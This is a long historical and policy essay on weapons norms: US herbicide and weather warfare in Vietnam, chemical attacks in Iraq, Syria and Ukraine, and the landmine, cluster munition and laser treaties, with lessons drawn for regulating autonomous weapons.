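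In 1961 South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, asked the United States to help spray herbicides from the air. The British had used herbicides against insurgents' crops in Malaya a few years earlier. Some officials in Washington feared charges of barbarism, according to *Operation Ranch Hand*, the air force's history of the program (Buckingham, 1982). President Kennedy approved a limited experiment and required the American embassy, the military command and the South Vietnamese government to agree to each mission.

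Spraying began in January 1962, and officials relaxed the controls over the next few years. By 1971 the air force had sprayed nearly 19 million gallons of herbicide to strip the jungle of cover and destroy the enemy's food. At least 11 million gallons were Agent Orange, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans and Agent Orange* (1994). Kennedy's officials had treated each flight as a sensitive decision, but their successors came to treat spraying as ordinary military work, which fits Bode and Huelss's idea of normalization well.

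Foreign governments tried to reverse that. On 16 December 1969, three weeks after Nixon's speech, the General Assembly declared that international law, as embodied in the Geneva Protocol, forbade the use in war of chemicals toxic to people, animals or plants. The vote was 80 in favour and 3 against, with 36 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons*, 1969). The votes against came from the United States and Australia, which were fighting in Vietnam, and Portugal, which was fighting in its African colonies. The resolution was not binding, and American aircraft continued to spray.

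A health scare at home did more to stop the use of Agent Orange than the vote did. An American study had found that 2,4,5-T, one of its two main ingredients, caused birth defects in laboratory animals. On 15 April 1970 the government restricted 2,4,5-T in the United States, and the Pentagon temporarily suspended Agent Orange in Vietnam, where aircraft had been spraying up to 200,000 gallons of it a month. Within days General Creighton Abrams, the American commander there, asked for permission to resume spraying in thinly populated, enemy-held areas. The Joint Chiefs argued that clearing the jungle saved lives by exposing enemy camps and reducing the number of soldiers needed to guard bases. The substitute, Agent White, took four months to work, compared with three or four weeks for Agent Orange.

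As the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had warned, the temporary ban proved very hard to lift. In May the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University made the administration wary of further controversy, and in June the Pentagon extended the ban. The last flight to clear jungle with Agent Orange was in April, but spraying around American bases continued for another six months, according to the War Legacies Project's *Why Agent Orange?*.

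While still at war, the United States stopped using a herbicide its commanders wanted, but it did so because of a possible health risk, not because it accepted that spraying was an illegitimate way to fight. The spraying program was already shrinking as American troops withdrew, and the government did not renounce herbicides. According to the War Legacies Project, missions to destroy crops with other chemicals continued until 7 January 1971, and South Vietnamese forces sprayed the remaining stocks of those chemicals until 1972.

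Critics attacked crop destruction on different grounds. In August 1970 Meselson and a colleague flew over sprayed fields that American officials said had fed enemy soldiers. They told the American ambassador that the size of the fields and the number of houses suggested that mountain villagers were growing just enough food for themselves. Ivan Bennett, a White House scientific adviser, had already recommended ending crop destruction because its benefits were doubtful and its political costs high. But he admitted he had no convincing argument against the military value of tear gas or of clearing jungle.

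Officials treated a permanent rule on tear gas and herbicides as a matter for later wars. The government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) mentions a new study of their use "in war after Vietnam". Leading senators would not approve the Geneva Protocol while the administration insisted that it allowed both. President Ford broke the deadlock by maintaining that the protocol allowed them but giving up most uses. His *Executive Order 11850* (1975) renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except on and immediately around American bases, and the first use of tear gas, except to save lives, for example when rescuing downed aircrews. The president must approve any such use in advance.

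Ford signed the order on 8 April 1975, two years after the last American combat troops left Vietnam and three weeks before Saigon fell. The order is national policy rather than a treaty obligation, so any later president could revoke it. None has, but the United States has not since fought a long jungle war in which its commanders would miss herbicides as Abrams did.

### Making rain over the Ho Chi Minh Trail

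From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over Indochina, mainly above the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of routes through Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. They released silver and lead iodide to lengthen the monsoon, soften roads and wash out river crossings. Lethbridge News Now reports 2,602 flights and 47,409 seeding cartridges.

A victim can't easily tell artificial rain from bad weather, so the operation came to light only through a leak. The columnist Jack Anderson reported it in March 1971. Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* recounts how Senator Claiborne Pell asked the Pentagon about it and, after three months, learned only that the information was secret. Pell published the correspondence and, with thirteen other senators, proposed a ban on such warfare and on research into it. The flights continued for more than a year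 after Anderson's column. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* describes the classified briefing in 1974 where Pell heard the full story. Defense officials said the results had been limited and that they could not verify them.

American commanders thought cloud seeding useful enough to continue it for five years, but it had ended by the time treaty negotiations began. The Soviet Union proposed a ban at the United Nations in 1974. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts the next year, and governments began signing the Environmental Modification Convention in May 1977.

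The convention forbids members to use environmental modification against one another if it has "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", and any one of these is enough. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season, and "severe" to mean serious or significant harm to human life, natural resources or the economy. Mexico and other critics objected that the treaty seemed to permit anything below this threshold. An air force could still seed clouds to flood one road for a week. The campaign over the Ho Chi Minh Trail might have broken the treaty, since it covered a large area for whole rainy seasons, but only if it had produced the intended rain.

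Later attempts to protect the environment from ordinary weapons had less American support. According to *Protecting the environment in armed conflict* (2023), an article in the ICRC's law journal, the United States has declined to accept many of the proposed rules. These rules would restrict bombing and shelling, which the United States still relies on.

### Public pressure and military value

Military value explains which weapons the United States gave up in 1969 better than public pressure does. Critics were angriest about the chemicals American forces were using in Vietnam, including tear gas, but Nixon kept those. He renounced biological weapons, which his advisers thought nearly useless.

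The war helped bring about the ban on germ weapons, although nobody was using them in it. Their low military value does not explain the timing, because they had been slow and unpredictable for years. No administration had thoroughly reviewed the policy since the early 1950s, and Laird asked for a review because of the criticism, much of which came from the war. Nixon also expected political credit. Wampler writes that the day after the speech, Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this because people had not trusted Johnson enough.

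Agent Orange is the strongest counterexample to the idea that states give up only what they do not need. General Abrams, the U.S. commander in Vietnam, wanted to use it, and the replacement herbicide was slower, but civilian leaders still refused. They could do so because the United States was already leaving Vietnam and defoliation would not decide whether it lost. Civilian leaders would probably find it harder to overrule an army fighting for its country's survival.

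The pressure also depended on critics' ability to get information. A newspaper column exposed the cloud seeding, senators could publish the Pentagon's evasions, and Meselson's team surveyed Vietnam in helicopters that American officials provided. Soviet citizens had no comparable way to challenge Biopreparat, and their government built up the biological weapons that Nixon had abandoned.

Criticism of military AI could lead to a similar bargain. A government criticized for its drones might renounce something it does not want to do, such as letting software launch nuclear weapons, and exempt the drones it is using.

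## Poison gas since 1980: violations in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine, and attempts at repair

Armies seldom used poison gas in the first decades after 1945. The main exception was Egypt's attacks in Yemen in the 1960s. Iraq then used gas on a large scale for five years in the 1980s. Syria's government did so from 2012, and Ukraine accuses Russia of thousands of attacks with tear gas and other chemicals since 2022. Over the same decades, governments made the ban much stricter.

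### Iraq breaks the ban and gains from it

Iraq and Iran had both joined the Geneva Protocol by 1931, so the ban applied when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. In 1983 Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian infantry, who were attacking in numbers it struggled to stop. In early 1984 it added tabun, becoming the first state to use a nerve agent in war. Germany had made tabun during the Second World War but had not used it. Iraq later told United Nations inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 140 tons of tabun and more than 600 tons of sarin, another nerve agent.

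In March 1984 experts sent by the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun. The president of the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not say who had used them. A presidential statement named Iraq in March 1986, but none of the Council's wartime resolutions did, and the Council imposed no sanctions. Several of its permanent members wanted to prevent an Iranian victory. The Soviet Union and France were Iraq's main arms suppliers. The United States publicly condemned the gas attacks in March 1984, but it restored diplomatic relations with Iraq that November and later gave it intelligence about Iranian forces.

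On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft bombed Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured. Mustard gas and nerve agents killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, nearly all of them civilians. Iran flew in foreign journalists, whose photographs caused far more outrage than the deaths of Iranian soldiers had. The American State Department condemned Iraq but suggested that Iran might also have used gas there. In May the Security Council called on both sides to stop using gas. After Iraq gassed more Kurdish villages that August, the American Senate voted for sanctions, but the Reagan administration opposed them and they never became law.

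Iraqi officials denied using gas for most of the war. In July 1988 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted it but said that Iran had used gas first, the same defence Germany had used in 1915. UN teams examined Iraqi soldiers with chemical injuries but never established that Iran was responsible. By then gas had helped Iraq win back territory, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that month. Exhaustion and missile attacks on Tehran also pushed Iran towards the ceasefire, but Iraq had broken the ban for five years and had reason to think that doing so had helped it.

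### Repairs that did not need Iraq's consent

Iraq had bought much of the equipment and many of the ingredients for its poison gas from Western companies, often as supplies for pesticide factories. After the UN's findings in 1984, several governments restricted such exports, but their lists differed, so Iraqi buyers could order in one country what another had refused to sell. In June 1985 Australia brought fifteen governments and the European Commission together in Brussels to compare lists. They became known as the Australia Group, which now has more than forty members. The group has no treaty. Its members agree on which chemicals and equipment to control, and each then issues or refuses export licences under its own law.

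The group could form during a war because neither side had to join it, but it did not stop Iraq. The trader Frans van Anraat kept selling Iraq an ingredient of mustard gas until 1988, and a Dutch court later convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Governments that sell chips and sensors for drones could coordinate in the same way, though many of those parts also have civilian uses, and some of those governments are arming one side.

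The other wartime repair concerned evidence. In November 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, Pérez de Cuéllar, to investigate any report of chemical or biological attacks that a member state brought forward. He had been investigating such reports since 1984, and the request gave this work a firmer basis. An investigation does not need a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it, but investigators still need permission to enter a country. When Kurdish refugees reached Turkey in 1988 with accounts of new gas attacks, Iraq and Turkey both refused to admit a UN team.

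### From the Paris conference to a ban with inspectors

In January 1989, five months after the ceasefire took effect, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol. Their declaration did not name Iraq, which took part, but it urged diplomats in Geneva to finish the chemical weapons treaty they had been discussing for years.

The 1991 Gulf War was an early test of whether the norm had recovered. Iraq still had gas but did not use it against the American-led coalition, which had warned of severe retaliation. In March, after its defeat, Iraq dropped sarin bombs on Shia rebels near Karbala, according to the American-led team that searched the country for weapons after 2003. Since the rebels could not retaliate, fear explains Iraq's restraint towards the coalition better than respect for the ban does. UN inspectors then supervised the destruction of Iraq's stocks, as the ceasefire required.

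The war also changed the American position on the new treaty. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush stopped insisting that the United States be allowed to keep a small stock of chemical weapons until other countries had joined and to retaliate with gas. The Soviet Union had already accepted intrusive inspections. Over three days in January 1993, 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997.

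The convention closed the main gaps left in 1925. It forbids members to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, even in retaliation, and it allows no reservations. Members must destroy their stocks and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to harm people with it, so the ban covers chlorine when it is used as a weapon, even though waterworks also use it. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The convention now has 193 members, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the members' last declared stocks.

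### Syria gives up its sarin and turns to chlorine

Syria had a large chemical arsenal, mainly to deter Israel, and had not joined the convention when its civil war began in 2011. In August 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons a "red line". On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, the rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400. A UN team already in Damascus under the Secretary-General's mechanism confirmed that sarin had been used, but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets.

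The United States prepared air strikes, the British Parliament voted against taking part, and Obama postponed the attack. In September the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously, Syria joined the convention in October, and by August 2014 foreign teams had destroyed the most dangerous of its 1,300 tons of declared chemicals. Syria had accepted a ban and surrendered most of its chemical arsenal in the middle of a war, under threat of attack, and no other wartime agreement on gas has achieved nearly as much.

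But Syria did not obey the ban it had accepted. In the spring of 2014, while ships were still removing its chemicals, government helicopters made at least 43 chlorine attacks in three months on towns in northern Hama. The figure comes from *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin. The study reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks from December 2012 to April 2018 and accepted 336, each supported by at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. It attributes about 98 percent of the accepted attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. About 90 percent of the accepted attacks came after the Ghouta attack.

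At least 89 percent of the attacks used chlorine, which the Syrian army could easily buy and put into the improvised "barrel bombs" it was already dropping. Chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin, so its use was less likely to make international headlines. Medical workers counted 188 direct deaths from chlorine and more than 5,000 injured. The disarmament deal therefore probably saved lives by removing most of the sarin, even though chemical attacks became more frequent.

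Gas also had military value, mainly away from the front. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that the government used it with sieges and bombing to punish civilians in rebel areas until they fled or demanded that the rebels surrender. In the 2018 offensive against Eastern Ghouta, local rescuers counted 19 chlorine attacks among more than 23,000 projectiles, yet survivors described a constant fear of gas. On 7 April a gas attack killed at least 43 people in Douma, and the city surrendered the next day.

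### Naming the culprit

Syria and Russia blamed the rebels or said the attacks were staged, so the argument turned to who had the authority to name the attacker. The fact-finding mission that the OPCW set up in April 2014 could establish only whether someone had used chemicals. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW investigation with the power to assign blame. The investigation held the Syrian government responsible for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhoun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the mandate, which expired that November.

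The convention's members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including the one on Douma. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. They could take both decisions because the convention allows decisions by a two-thirds majority. Syria or Russia alone could have blocked both under the consensus rule of the CCW, where states are discussing autonomous weapons.

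### What the air strikes achieved

Three days after the Khan Shaykhoun attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it had come from. A week after Douma, American, British and French forces struck three sites linked to the chemical program. Schneider and Lütkefend, who by early 2019 knew of no sarin attack after 2017 and no chlorine attack after Douma, conclude that both strikes restored deterrence. Their data only partly support this, because chlorine attacks continued for a year after the first strike, which therefore deterred sarin attacks at most.

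There is stronger evidence that the second strike worked, although by then the government was winning and had less need of gas. In 2019 and 2020 it attacked Idlib province, where it had used chlorine heavily in 2015. The United States accused it of only one chlorine attack during this campaign, in May 2019. By May 2020 GPPi had raised its total count of chemical attacks only to 349, and some of the additions may have been older incidents. The army still had helicopters and could still buy chlorine, so the low number of new attacks is consistent with deterrence.

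Inspectors got freer access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Working with the new authorities, OPCW teams visited eight undeclared sites in November 2025 and January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). A sample taken earlier at one of them had contained a chemical warfare agent. At a site near Aleppo, inspectors found more than a dozen large containers, but the 75 undeclared cylinders they were looking for were no longer there, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Syria's 2013 declaration of its arsenal was evidently incomplete.

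### Tear gas in Ukraine's trenches

The OPCW has confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas, at the front in Ukraine. Its first report, in November 2024, concerned an attack near the village of Illinka that September. Two laboratories working separately found CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024). In a second report, in February 2025, the OPCW confirmed CS in samples from three more incidents. In a third, in June 2025, it confirmed CS in seven samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

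None of these reports identified the attacker. Rozei (2025), in *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, quotes the organization's explanation that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". Russia disputed whether the samples had been kept secure throughout.

Governments allege much more. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War that can kill in high doses. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services called the use of both chemicals "standard practice", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *European spy agencies accuse Russia of widespread chemical weapons usage in Ukraine* (2025). They said the gas drives soldiers out of cover so that ordinary weapons can kill them. American troops used tear gas the same way in Vietnam.

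Ukraine had counted just over 4,000 cases by October 2024, according to Kyiv Independent's *UK slaps sanctions on Russian forces for chemical weapons use in Ukraine*. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that the total had reached 9,905 by June 2025, that 2,591 soldiers had sought medical care, and that most of the munitions were of unspecified types. It has since reported more than 12,500 cases by March 2026 and about 14,000 by November. These totals imply roughly 700 new cases a month from October 2024 to June 2025 and fewer than 200 a month since March 2026. The reason for the drop can't be determined from the totals alone. Russia may have been responding to pressure, the fighting may have changed, or units may have become less thorough in reporting.

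Punishment has been modest. Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops and their commander, General Igor Kirillov, in October 2024. That December, Ukraine's security service charged Kirillov with ordering chemical attacks and killed him with a bomb in Moscow the next day. The count of chemical attacks rose quickly in the following months, so neither step had an obvious deterrent effect.

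On 17 November 2026 the OPCW circulated a Ukrainian investigation of the Illinka attack. The investigators had found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a gas grenade being dropped on Ukrainian troops, and theirs was the first investigation to link the tear gas CS to the Russian military (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). The OPCW said that Ukraine's methods met its standards, which does not amount to finding Russia guilty. Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026).

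A week later, 34 countries and the European Union demanded that Russia stop using chemical agents and that the OPCW identify the perpetrators (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*). Russia also failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's governing council. Ukraine's foreign minister said it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (Ukrinform, 2026).

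### Does denial keep a norm alive?

One view is that a norm survives a violation if the violator denies it and others punish it. A rival view, which Schneider and Lütkefend apply to Syria, is that unpunished attacks erode the norm. The two views lead to different predictions about what the violator and other states will do next.

The Syrian government's behaviour supports the second view. It denied every attack, and most of the attacks came after the United States decided not to strike. The denials showed that Syria expected condemnation, but they did not protect people in Hama. Iraq also kept using gas for years while denying it.

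Other states behaved more as the first view predicts, even where violations went unpunished. After Iraq's success with gas, governments wrote a stricter treaty against it, and nearly every country joined. If that success had worn the norm away, we would expect governments to have lost interest in a ban and more armies to have adopted gas. No member has left the treaty over the war in Ukraine, although several of Russia's neighbours have left the one against landmines. There are some signs of wider use. In 2025 the United States concluded that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in its civil war, which Sudan denied. But armies have not gone back to using gas routinely, as they did in 1918.

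The norm also influenced which chemicals the violators chose. Syria moved from sarin to chlorine, and the gas inspectors have confirmed in Ukraine is one police forces use every day. Both are easier to deny or excuse than a nerve agent. An army that wanted to evade a rule on human control would probably also start with borderline practices, such as having an operator approve each strike in a second or two.

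Russia's denials are less reassuring because its own state media have contradicted them. RUSI's *Have Chemical Weapons been Used in Ukraine?* notes that the state-controlled Channel One reported the use of tear gas in May 2023. A year later, a reporter for the state broadcaster Russia Today presented a video of soldiers dropping a gas grenade, according to a statement by the UK (2024) to the OPCW. Russian diplomats still invoke the ban against Ukraine, which they accuse of firing chloropicrin munitions in January and April 2026 (Aleshin, 2026). But some Russian soldiers and journalists apparently see tear gas as a normal way to clear a trench, which is the normalization Bode and Huelss fear.

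Outside force did more to stop chemical attacks than denial did. Military defeat disarmed Iraq, and the threat of air strikes made Syria give up most of its sarin. No comparable force is available against Russia, which has nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Ukraine had residue that a laboratory could test and a video from a pro-Russian channel, but it still needed more than two years to publish its case on a single grenade.

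## Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers: bans made without the great powers, and their retreat

At a review conference in October 1995, the members of the CCW agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had adopted them. They failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, of which armies had already laid millions. A group of mostly small and middle-sized states then wrote their own landmine treaty in 1997. In 2008 many of them did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Since March 2025 one state has left the cluster munitions treaty and five have left the landmine treaty, all of them because of Russia.

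### A laser ban that the great powers accepted

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs when engineers began to build ones that could burn out a tank's sensors. These lasers could also destroy the crew's eyes. Some people thought blinding an enemy was kinder than killing one, but Sweden and Switzerland began to press for a ban in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC held four meetings of experts, who described laser blinding as a sudden injury that no doctor could repair. The ICRC worked mainly by persuading officials in private. The United States at first opposed a ban, then adopted its own policy against using blinding lasers and became one of the ban's main supporters.

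France and Germany wanted to forbid deliberate blinding with any weapon, a rule on conduct. Britain and the United States wanted to ban only lasers designed to blind, a rule on an object, and they prevailed. The resulting Protocol IV covers such lasers even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions", wording that avoided the "sole object" loophole of the 1899 gas declaration. But it does not cover accidental blinding by a rangefinder, so armies kept all the lasers they relied on.

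No army is known to have used a banned laser in war since then. This is modest evidence that armies are obeying the ban, because they have many other ways to stop a gunner.

### How the landmine campaign left the CCW

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a wire. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, aid and human rights groups began publishing field hospital figures showing how many people mines were maiming. In 1992 several of these groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which more than a thousand organizations eventually joined. Campaigners showed photographs of victims, added up the cost of lost farmland, and cited studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

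France asked for a CCW review conference, which met in 1995 and 1996. It decided by consensus, so the states that relied most on mines could limit the result. The revised protocol of May 1996 restricted "dumb" mines, which can stay live for decades, but still allowed "smart" ones that disarm themselves.

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted to go further to Ottawa that October. Fifty states took part and 24 sent observers, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). At the end, Axworthy asked them to return within fourteen months to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria circulated a draft, and governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before settling the text in Oslo in September 1997.

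The organizers gave full voting rights only to states that had endorsed the goal of a ban. Other states and the campaigners could observe. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide. China, India and Russia stayed out of the negotiations. The United States went to Oslo and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but the other states refused. In December 122 governments signed the treaty, and it took effect in March 1999.

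The treaty forbids members to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations. The ban covers mines that a person's presence or touch sets off. A Claymore mine, which fires steel balls in one direction, is therefore lawful if a soldier watching the path triggers it by hand, but unlawful if a tripwire does. In effect, the treaty already bans one simple kind of weapon that kills without a human decision. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence would trigger follows the same logic. A violation is easier to prove with mines, however, because anyone who digs one up can see how it works.

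### What the treaties changed

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Production has fallen and trade between states has nearly ended, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Global Rift reports that 99 states had mined land in 1999 and 57 in 2024.

Recorded casualties fell at first, from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013. They have since risen, partly because armed groups lay large numbers of homemade mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) counts 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, about 19 a day, including victims of other unexploded weapons. Half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. Both sides in Myanmar's civil war lay mines, and Syrian civilians returned to mined land after the government fell. The recent withdrawals cannot explain the increase, because the first took effect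 only in the last days of 2025.

The treaty's influence on outsiders is harder to measure. Russia used mines in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan mined their border during a crisis in 2001–02, so Global Rift is too generous when it says that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using them. The claim fits the United States better. The American government had stopped exporting mines before the treaty existed, and its forces have hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. In 2022 it adopted most of the treaty's core rules as national policy, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2022* (2022). But the United States had fought mostly weaker enemies far from home, so it gave up little by not using mines.

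The cluster munitions campaign argued that a small bomb left unexploded is in practice a landmine. At a CCW conference in 2006, a few months after Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, only 25 states supported a Swedish call for a new agreement. Norway invited governments to Oslo anyway, and several European states soon joined the effort. According to Humanity & Inclusion (2026), governments adopted the resulting treaty in May 2008 and it took effect in August 2010.

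No member of the cluster munitions treaty is known to have used the weapons since joining, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). This proves little, because most members have not fought a large land war in that time. More impressively, 42 members destroyed their entire declared stocks, which held 179 million small bombs, even though some had bought the weapons to stop a Soviet invasion. The landmine treaty has had violations, and the first confirmed use by a member's own forces was in Yemen in 2011.

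### Rosert and Sauer on the campaign against killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons learned from these successes, and some now want to leave the CCW too. In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer asked whether the earlier methods suited autonomous weapons. They compared how the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons described the issue, how they won allies and put pressure on governments, and which forum they chose.

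Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign was good at winning allies and educating diplomats, but they also found three weaknesses, including its message and its demand for a ban on a category of weapon. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it sounds like science fiction and lets opponents dismiss the subject as premature. The campaign also relied on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which better software might disprove. The demand for a ban was weak because autonomy does not fit into a single category of weapon and, unlike mines and lasers, causes no characteristic injury that campaigners could show.

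The third weakness was the campaign's growing interest in leaving the CCW. Only thirty CCW members supported a ban in 2020, and no government was leading the effort as Canada had on landmines and Norway had on cluster munitions.

Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, even if the machine makes no mistakes. They also recommended seeking a duty to keep human control instead of a ban, and using majority voting within the CCW, whose founding treaty does not strictly require consensus.

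The Geneva talks have since moved towards the duty that Rosert and Sauer recommended. Their advice on voting is less convincing, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia or the United States could lose a vote and still stay outside the rule, as both stayed outside the landmine ban. The laser ban succeeded under consensus because the United States had already changed its mind. The dignity argument would still apply if the software improved, but an army that accepted it would have to reject a weapon even when the weapon was more accurate than its soldiers. Rosert and Sauer chose two campaigns that succeeded, so their comparison cannot show which methods made the difference, as they partly acknowledge.

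### Both weapons return in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the treaty, have both used cluster munitions since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. In July 2023 President Joe Biden agreed to send American cluster munitions because Ukraine was running out of ordinary artillery shells. Ukraine promised not to fire them into cities or into Russia, and to record where it used them so that those areas could be cleared later. The United States had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Britain and Canada, which had joined the treaty, restated their opposition to the weapons but kept supporting Ukraine.

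American policy has since hardened. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against it, while 138 states voted in favour, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, partly through a Bulgarian company. Bulgaria is a party to the treaty, so the plan will test whether it enforces the ban against its own companies.

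Landmines posed a more direct legal problem because Ukraine had belonged to the treaty since 2006. It had already missed its deadline for destroying its stocks. Russia, which never joined, has laid huge numbers of mines, and almost a quarter of Ukraine may be contaminated. Dense Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's offensive in 2023. Many of those mines were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, but soldiers on foot find these much harder to clear when anti-personnel mines are laid among them. This weakened the campaign's old argument that the banned mines had little military value.

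Researchers for the campaign found in 2023 that Ukraine had also used anti-personnel mines (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) described growing indications that Ukraine had used them, though the scale was unclear. In November 2024 Biden approved supplying Ukraine with American mines, two years after bringing American policy closer to the treaty. Officials stressed that these mines need a battery and become inert within weeks. The CCW had accepted this kind of distinction between mines in 1996, but the treaty does not, so Ukraine could not lawfully receive them.

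### Five countries leave, and one suspends

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not rule out an effective weapon that Russia was using. At least 47 countries condemned the decision.

Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons, but they promised to keep respecting the laws that protect civilians. Finland, which has NATO's longest border with Russia, soon announced that it also intended to leave. It had joined the treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines.

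A member can leave the landmine treaty by giving its reasons and six months' notice. If it is fighting a war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). All five were at peace, so the wartime rule did not delay them, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. A speaker at the launch of the campaign's annual report called the withdrawals "deeply disturbing" but accepted that they were legal (UN Geneva, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025).

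Ukraine could not lawfully leave the landmine treaty because it was at war. On 21 July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The UN Geneva speaker replied that the treaty's words "under any circumstances", taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention, plainly include war. The speaker added that the treaty's ban on reservations also rules out exemptions that a member grants itself.

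The legal objection is strong. General treaty law sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, but states that agreed to stay bound during a war clearly foresaw war. Ukraine's complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss, because the landmine treaty, unlike the 1925 Geneva Protocol, binds a member even if its invader has never joined.

The landmine treaty now has 162 members, counting Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, it had 166 before the withdrawals, and Lebanon has joined since. The cluster munitions treaty has 112 members, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it.

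### Does leaving a treaty show that its norm is dying?

One can read the withdrawals as a sign of the treaty's strength. Five governments that wanted mines gave formal reasons and waited six months, although they could have bought mines secretly. Ukraine devised a legal theory to excuse its position. By the test that Finnemore and Sikkink applied to American mines in Korea, all six behaved as if they expected objections.

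But following the exit procedure mainly shows respect for treaties in general, since Finland would presumably give proper notice before leaving a fisheries agreement too. Leaving openly may also damage a norm more than breaking it and lying. Syria's denials left the ban on gas unchallenged in principle, whereas Poland and Finland, both well-regarded democracies, have said publicly that a responsible army may need landmines.

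Other governments' reactions give mixed evidence. Human Rights Watch counted at least 22 members that expressed concern about the five landmine withdrawals, fewer than half the number that condemned Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty. Governments may have been getting used to withdrawals, or reluctant to criticize so many exposed allies at once. But no country outside Russia's neighbourhood has left. Lebanon joined the landmine treaty despite its repeated wars with Israel. The Marshall Islands and Tonga also joined, though neither has any use for mines.

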